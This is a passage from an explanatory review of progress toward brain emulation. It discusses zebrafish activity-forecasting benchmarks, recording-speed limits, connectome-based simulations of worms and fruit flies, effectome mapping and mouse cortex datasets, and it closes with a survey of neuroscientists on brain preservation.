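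According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the video model was more accurate than the others when the models were given only a short stretch of past activity, and about as accurate when they were given a longer one. In the ninth condition, it did better on the next time step than on later ones. Training it first on recordings from two other fish did not help. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction remains a challenge for both approaches, but they caution against concluding much from one failed attempt to transfer learning between fish.

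The score is the average absolute difference between predicted and actual brightness, so a model that predicts very little activity can score well. If a neuron has a brightness of 1 for five seconds out of every hundred and 0 for the rest, a model that always predicts 0 has an average error of 0.05 but misses every event.

A bigger problem is that two hours is very short for so many neurons. The training portion covers 70,000 cells at about 5,000 moments, which gives 350 million measurements. But any cell might influence any other, so there are 4.9 billion possible connections. Many of the measurements are also partly redundant, because a neuron's brightness often changes little from one second to the next.

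The fish's connectome could shorten that list. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped a piece of zebrafish brainstem in 2024 in which about 3,000 neurons were connected by 75,000 synapses, so fewer than 1% of the possible pairs were connected. If the same proportion held for the ZAPBench fish, at most about 40 million connections would remain, far fewer than the number of measurements.

Lueckmann and colleagues chose a fish whose brain is also being mapped, because modellers will then be able to build the wiring into their forecasts. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus have already scanned the fish's brain with an electron microscope. Schons estimates that the zebrafish work has cost over $10 million since 2019 and taken hundreds of rounds of trial and error. In January 2026 people were still checking the computer's tracing, and he expected the full connectome later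 that year.

It will still be the brain of one fish. Larvae develop so quickly that the brains of two fish hours apart in age can differ substantially, which makes it harder to combine data from several fish than from several worms.

### What one measurement a second misses

Some neurons in the larval zebrafish's cerebellum fire about nine times a second, so a recording at 1 Hz takes one measurement for every nine spikes. The glow of a sensor such as GCaMP7f halves about every 150 milliseconds, so the glow from a spike just after one measurement fades by about 99% before the next. If the neuron fires steadily, three quarters of the brightness in each measurement comes from about three of the nine spikes, those in the last 0.3 seconds. If it fires all nine in a quick burst and then stays silent for 0.8 seconds before the measurement, the glow fades by about 97% and the measurement may show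 almost nothing. A slower sensor would retain more of the glow from earlier spikes but blur the spikes together.

Slow recording also loses the order of events. At 1 Hz, two neurons that take turns firing, 50 milliseconds apart, appear always active together. They then pose the same problem as inputs A and B in the earlier example. A recording fast enough to show them firing at different times would avoid this problem.

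Voltage imaging is fast enough to capture spikes. The zebrafish voltage recording mentioned earlier, by Wang and colleagues in 2023, covered 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at over 200 Hz. Recording the entire larval brain at that rate would take 20 million data points a second, three to four times what they achieved. The corresponding gap for the mouse is a factor of 7,000, so the larva is by far the better candidate for a complete recording at this speed. However, Wang and colleagues presented data from only one fish, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe the techniques as still in development. Longer sessions will also be difficult because bright light quickly wears out voltage sensors.

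All of these recordings were made with the fish's head held still, which rules out much of its natural behaviour. A freely swimming larva darts at up to 10 centimetres a second and can spin at nearly two turns a second. Some experimenters follow it by moving the chamber, but this makes the fish swim less often, more slowly and less far. In 2024 Chai and colleagues imaged activity across the brains of freely swimming larvae, but calcium sensors are still too slow to follow the rapid changes in activity during a hunt.

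### The fruit fly

Researchers have mapped the fruit fly's whole brain in both sexes, but the largest single-cell recording Schons cites covers only about 1,500 of its 140,000 neurons, or 1%, at 8 to 12 Hz. Meeting the 90% threshold would require recording more than 80 times as many. The fly gets its oxygen through air-filled tubes that branch into the brain, and these scatter and distort light. Two-photon microscopes, which see much deeper into a mouse brain, often reach only about 0.1 millimetres through a fly's intact outer shell. Removing part of the shell and the tubes near the surface can roughly double that depth, but the cell bodies are tightly packed and mostly only 2 to 6 micrometres across. In 2025 Gauthey and colleagues imaged the whole brain 28 times a second, but each point in their images was about ten times too large to pick out single cells reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues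 suggest a way around the tubes. The fly's cell bodies lie mostly in a layer around the outside of the brain, so a microscope might film them without looking deep inside, and researchers could then map the same fly's wiring to identify each cell.

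## Whether wiring and molecular data can replace recordings

Nobody expects to record every neuron in a mouse or human brain soon, so Schons and his co-authors propose predicting the missing activity from brain structure. Researchers would first record the neurons of a worm, fish or fly, map the same animal's wiring and molecules, and work out how its structure gives rise to its activity. They would then apply what they learned to a larger brain for which they had a complete structural map but only scattered recordings. Schons's mouse and human forecasts are based on this speculative method, called structure-to-function inference. He finds it "surprisingly underexplored" and suggests a series of progressively larger studies, probably costing tens of millions of dollars, to find out what kinds of data it needs and how much.

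### What a wiring map leaves out

An electron microscope shows where neurons meet but reveals little of their chemistry. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the images mostly lack the transmitter each neuron releases, the receptors on the receiving cell, and the distribution of ion channels (the pores through which charged atoms enter and leave a cell). These affect how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires.

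Peptides can determine whether a connection excites or inhibits. The worm neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate. But Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* that AFD also signals with a peptide, and that the overall effect is excitatory. A modeller who knew only about the glutamate and its receptor would wrongly treat the connection as inhibitory.

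Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that technicians can stain it for particular proteins, can supply some of this information. Schons warns that a good model might need hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few. A preserved brain also records only one moment. Neuromodulators such as dopamine change how neurons respond, so the same wiring can produce different activity at different times.

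### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts how signals travel. They bred worms whose neurons respond to purple light and carry a calcium sensor. They held each worm still and used a roughly cell-sized laser spot to activate one neuron every 30 seconds while filming the others. Across 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

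The team then simulated the same stimulations using the worm's connectome and standard assumptions about how neurons behave. Pairs predicted to respond strongly tended to respond more. But across all pairs, the predicted response sizes fitted the measurements worse than guessing the average response every time. The researchers next used a computer to find the best-fitting strength and sign for every connection in the wiring map, without adding new ones. The fit improved but was still poor, so wrong synaptic strengths could not fully explain the mismatch.

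This is partly because some signals bypass synapses. Worm neurons release peptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. In 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed for this release, the signals matched the wiring somewhat better. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but stimulating it activated three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate entirely outside synapses, and some of these signals took effect in under a second.

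This is strong evidence against relying on wiring alone, but weaker evidence against relying on wiring and molecular data together. In most of the 53 pairs, the first neuron makes a peptide for which the second has a receptor, so a molecular map would have marked them as candidates, though it would not have shown how strong the signal was. The experiment is also limited because the genetic changes left the worms much less active than normal, and the simulation's assumptions about neurons may be wrong. Peptides may also matter less in mammals, where peptides have much further to drift.

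### Predicting fly behaviour from wiring

Wiring has been a better guide in the fruit fly. The simulation of feeding and grooming that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* has 127,400 neurons, all with identical properties. Each neuron's voltage *v* starts at −52 millivolts. If it rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and returns to rest. Otherwise it follows the equation

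*τ* d*v*/d*t* = *v*<sub>0</sub> − *v* + *g*

where *v*<sub>0</sub> is the resting voltage, *τ* is 20 milliseconds and *g* is the input from other neurons. When a neuron spikes, *g* in each cell it contacts jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, upwards if the first neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. The jump fades within milliseconds, before the voltage can catch up, so a spike arriving at one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron fires only if spikes arrive at about 160 excitatory synapses almost simultaneously.

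The team fitted only one number, the value of 0.275 millivolts. Everything else came from the connectome, from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter, and from earlier work on flies. The wiring mattered. With the real connection strengths, sugar signals activated a feeding motor neuron in every simulation. After the researchers shuffled the strengths at random, the signals activated it in only 1 of 100 simulations.

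The researchers checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct. Many of these predictions came from a screen of 106 types of neuron. The team switched on each type with light and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. The model was right about 101 types. But only 14 types made the fly extend its proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92. The model's more impressive result was identifying 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm. Outside this screen, its accuracy was 84%.

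The model also led to discoveries. Earlier work suggested that Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. The simulation predicted that they would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. In the grooming circuit, one group of antennal neurons has 78 synapses onto a cell that triggers grooming, but the model predicted that the group would barely activate it, and calcium imaging in living flies confirmed this. Nobody could have predicted this from the number of synapses between the two, since a similar group with 103 synapses activates the cell strongly.

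Some of the failures follow from the model's assumptions. Every simulated neuron is silent until something stimulates it, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Shiu and colleagues suspect that a neuron called Phantom promotes feeding by silencing another inhibitory cell, which can't happen in a model where that cell is already silent. The model also leaves out peptides and the direct electrical links between neurons, called gap junctions. The team tested the model on two circuits, both of which biologists already understood. Most connectome-based models had likewise predicted simple, familiar functions, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*.

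The fly and worm results conflict less than they seem to. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether particular neurons take part in a behaviour, and they doubt that the model's firing rates are accurate. Randi and colleagues asked how large each response would be. An emulation also has to get the size and timing of responses right, so the worm experiment is the more relevant test.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found a way to set unknown parameters without recordings. They built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses until it could detect motion. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. However, modellers can use this method only if they know roughly what a circuit is for, which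 is much easier to determine for motion detection than for most of the human cortex.

### The 2026 fly model with a body

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the Shiu model's equations and numbers, unchanged, to another fly's connectome. This connectome has 172,433 neurons and includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs. Before running the simulations, the team wrote down pass criteria for 15 pathways with known functions. Seven passed, but two of those passes are doubtful. Both pathways begin with steering neurons, which increased the drive to the legs on their own side, as the criteria required. In the simulated body, this turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

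Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input. Several of the others failed because the connectome is incomplete. For example, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump when an object looms. In the simulation, visual neurons activated the giant fibre, but the giant fibre could not activate the motor neuron for the jump because only 13 synapses connect the two. In a living fly, much of the signal travels through gap junctions, which the connectome omits. The pathway worked once the team added an artificial link equivalent to about 100 synapses on each side.

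The model was less accurate on smell. In real flies, 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about odours, respond to any one odour. In the simulation, 68% responded, and most kept firing after the odour had gone. The software that predicts transmitters had also mislabelled APL, a neuron that normally inhibits Kenyon cells, as excitatory. The researchers got realistic activity by weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. They knew what activity to aim for only because others had recorded Kenyon cells in living flies.

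Even so, when the team connected the original model to a simulated body, the fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses, compared with 18% when the wiring was scrambled. The wiring contributed less to this difference than it appears, because a hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's two sides and calculated each turn. The brain model supplied only one number to the rule, for how attractive the odour was. When the researchers fixed this number near its normal value in a simpler test with three sources, a fly with scrambled wiring found 2.55 of them on average.

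Minnick and colleagues were right to avoid training any part of the link between brain and body. They cite a project that connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body through a decoder trained to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly. A trained link can evidently make up for the wrong brain. Viewers of a video like Eon's therefore can't tell how much the wiring contributes to the movement unless they can compare it with the movement produced by scrambled wiring.

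### How many neurons researchers need to record

Wiring may be most useful when combined with a limited number of recordings. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, using pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a "teacher" network stands for a brain, and a "student" network has the same connections but starts without the right properties for individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons, then compared the rest.

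A small sample was enough to predict the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but the predictions failed when the student lacked the connectome. The connectome helps so much because it removes most of the unknowns. A fly brain has 139,255 neurons, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), so a modeller without a wiring map would have to consider about 19 billion possible connections. If the connections and their strengths were known and each neuron had two unknown properties, there would be fewer than 280,000 values to find.

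Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also found that the size of the sample needed depends on the number of independent patterns in the network's activity, not on the number of neurons. A small sample could therefore be enough for a large brain if its activity had few independent patterns. But the million-neuron mouse recordings by Manley and others showed no limit to the number of patterns, so a small sample may not be enough for a mouse even with a perfect wiring map. The student also began with the teacher's exact connections, whereas real connectomes contain errors, and the number of synapses is only a rough guide to a connection's strength.

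### The effectome

Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose using the connectome to plan perturbation experiments. An effectome is a map of how strongly each neuron affects each other neuron in a living brain. Passive recording can't provide one, because a hidden neuron *Z* may drive both *X* and *Y* and make them fire together even if *X* has no effect on *Y*. The researchers propose shining a randomly flickering laser on *X*. The flicker is unrelated to *Z*, so any trace of it in *Y* must have passed through *X*. The strength of the effect is then

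*β* = cov(*L*, *Y*) / cov(*L*, *X*)

where *L* is the laser's brightness and cov, the covariance, measures how much two signals vary together. If brightening the laser raises *X* by 2 units and *Y* by 1, then *β* is 0.5.

The difficulty is again the number of pairs, since the effect of A on B has to be measured separately from that of B on A. But only about 0.01% of the fly's nearly 20 billion pairs, or roughly 2 million, share a synapse. This count depends on how many weak connections are included. The connectome that Minnick and colleagues used lists 11.75 million connected pairs, or 0.04% of its total. Pospisil and colleagues start by assuming that unconnected neurons have almost no direct effect on each other and that connected neurons have effects proportional to the number of synapses between them. They then use measurements to correct these guesses.

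In simulations, this starting point made the estimates converge at least ten times faster. But the researchers built the simulated brain's true effects by distorting the connectome, so the connectome was bound to be a good guide to them. If many signals bypass synapses, as they do in the worm, the benefit will be smaller. The method can still find such signals, but it needs much more data.

Under the proposal, experimenters would not have to film the whole brain at once, which is one of the hardest requirements for recording. They could stimulate and record small groups of neurons in many flies, starting with the circuits that appear from the wiring to have the most influence, and combine the results. The finished map would describe only simple, proportional effects, which may change with the animal's state.

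In 2023, Haspel and others proposed reverse-engineering the worm's entire nervous system through systematic stimulation and recording. The atlas that Randi and colleagues published later that year does part of this. Because they stimulated only one neuron at a time, it does not show what happens when several inputs combine.

### From small animals to mammals

Rules learned in a worm, fish or fly may not hold in a mouse, whose neurons differ in shape and chemistry. Researchers could instead learn them from a piece of mouse brain. The MICrONS consortium recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, then mapped a cubic millimetre of that tissue containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. This is the largest dataset from a mammal that matches recordings to wiring, though people have checked the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons.

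A preprint based on these data, *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces*, reports a statistically significant match between similarity in neurons' structure and similarity in their activity. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but in a dataset this large, even a relationship too weak to predict what a particular neuron will do can be statistically significant.

At the density of the MICrONS sample, a whole mouse brain would have about 300 billion synapses. Nobody could measure the strength of each one, so modellers will need rules that apply to whole types of neurons. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* takes this approach in a 2026 model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. The model combines wiring data with electrical measurements of 19 cell types and Neuropixels recordings from living mice. The researchers trained it on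 responses to a limited set of moving striped patterns, and it then reproduced how different cell types respond to many other images. This is encouraging for a strategy based on partial recordings, but the model covers only about a thousandth of the mouse brain. It also reproduces the responses of cell types, whereas an emulation needs individual neurons to behave correctly.

Many neuroscientists take seriously the possibility that structure alone is enough. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Andrew McKenzie and Emil Kendziorra published a survey of 312 of them in 2025. According to a summary titled *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial*, 70.5% agreed that the pattern and strength of connections between neurons are the main way the brain maintains long-term memories. They did not agree on which physical details matter. Their median answer was about 40% when asked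 how likely it was that a whole brain emulation "could theoretically be created from a preserved brain".

Some accounts of the survey make this sound like a forecast. Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead* reported a 40% probability that people might one day be able to emulate a human brain. The original question included the word "theoretically", which makes it easier to say yes to because it sets aside whether anyone will develop the technology. A well-preserved brain also contains far more than a connectome, including receptors and other proteins that electron microscopes barely show. A neuroscientist could consistently believe both that a preserved brain holds all the necessary information and that researchers will need many recordings from living animals to learn how to interpret it.
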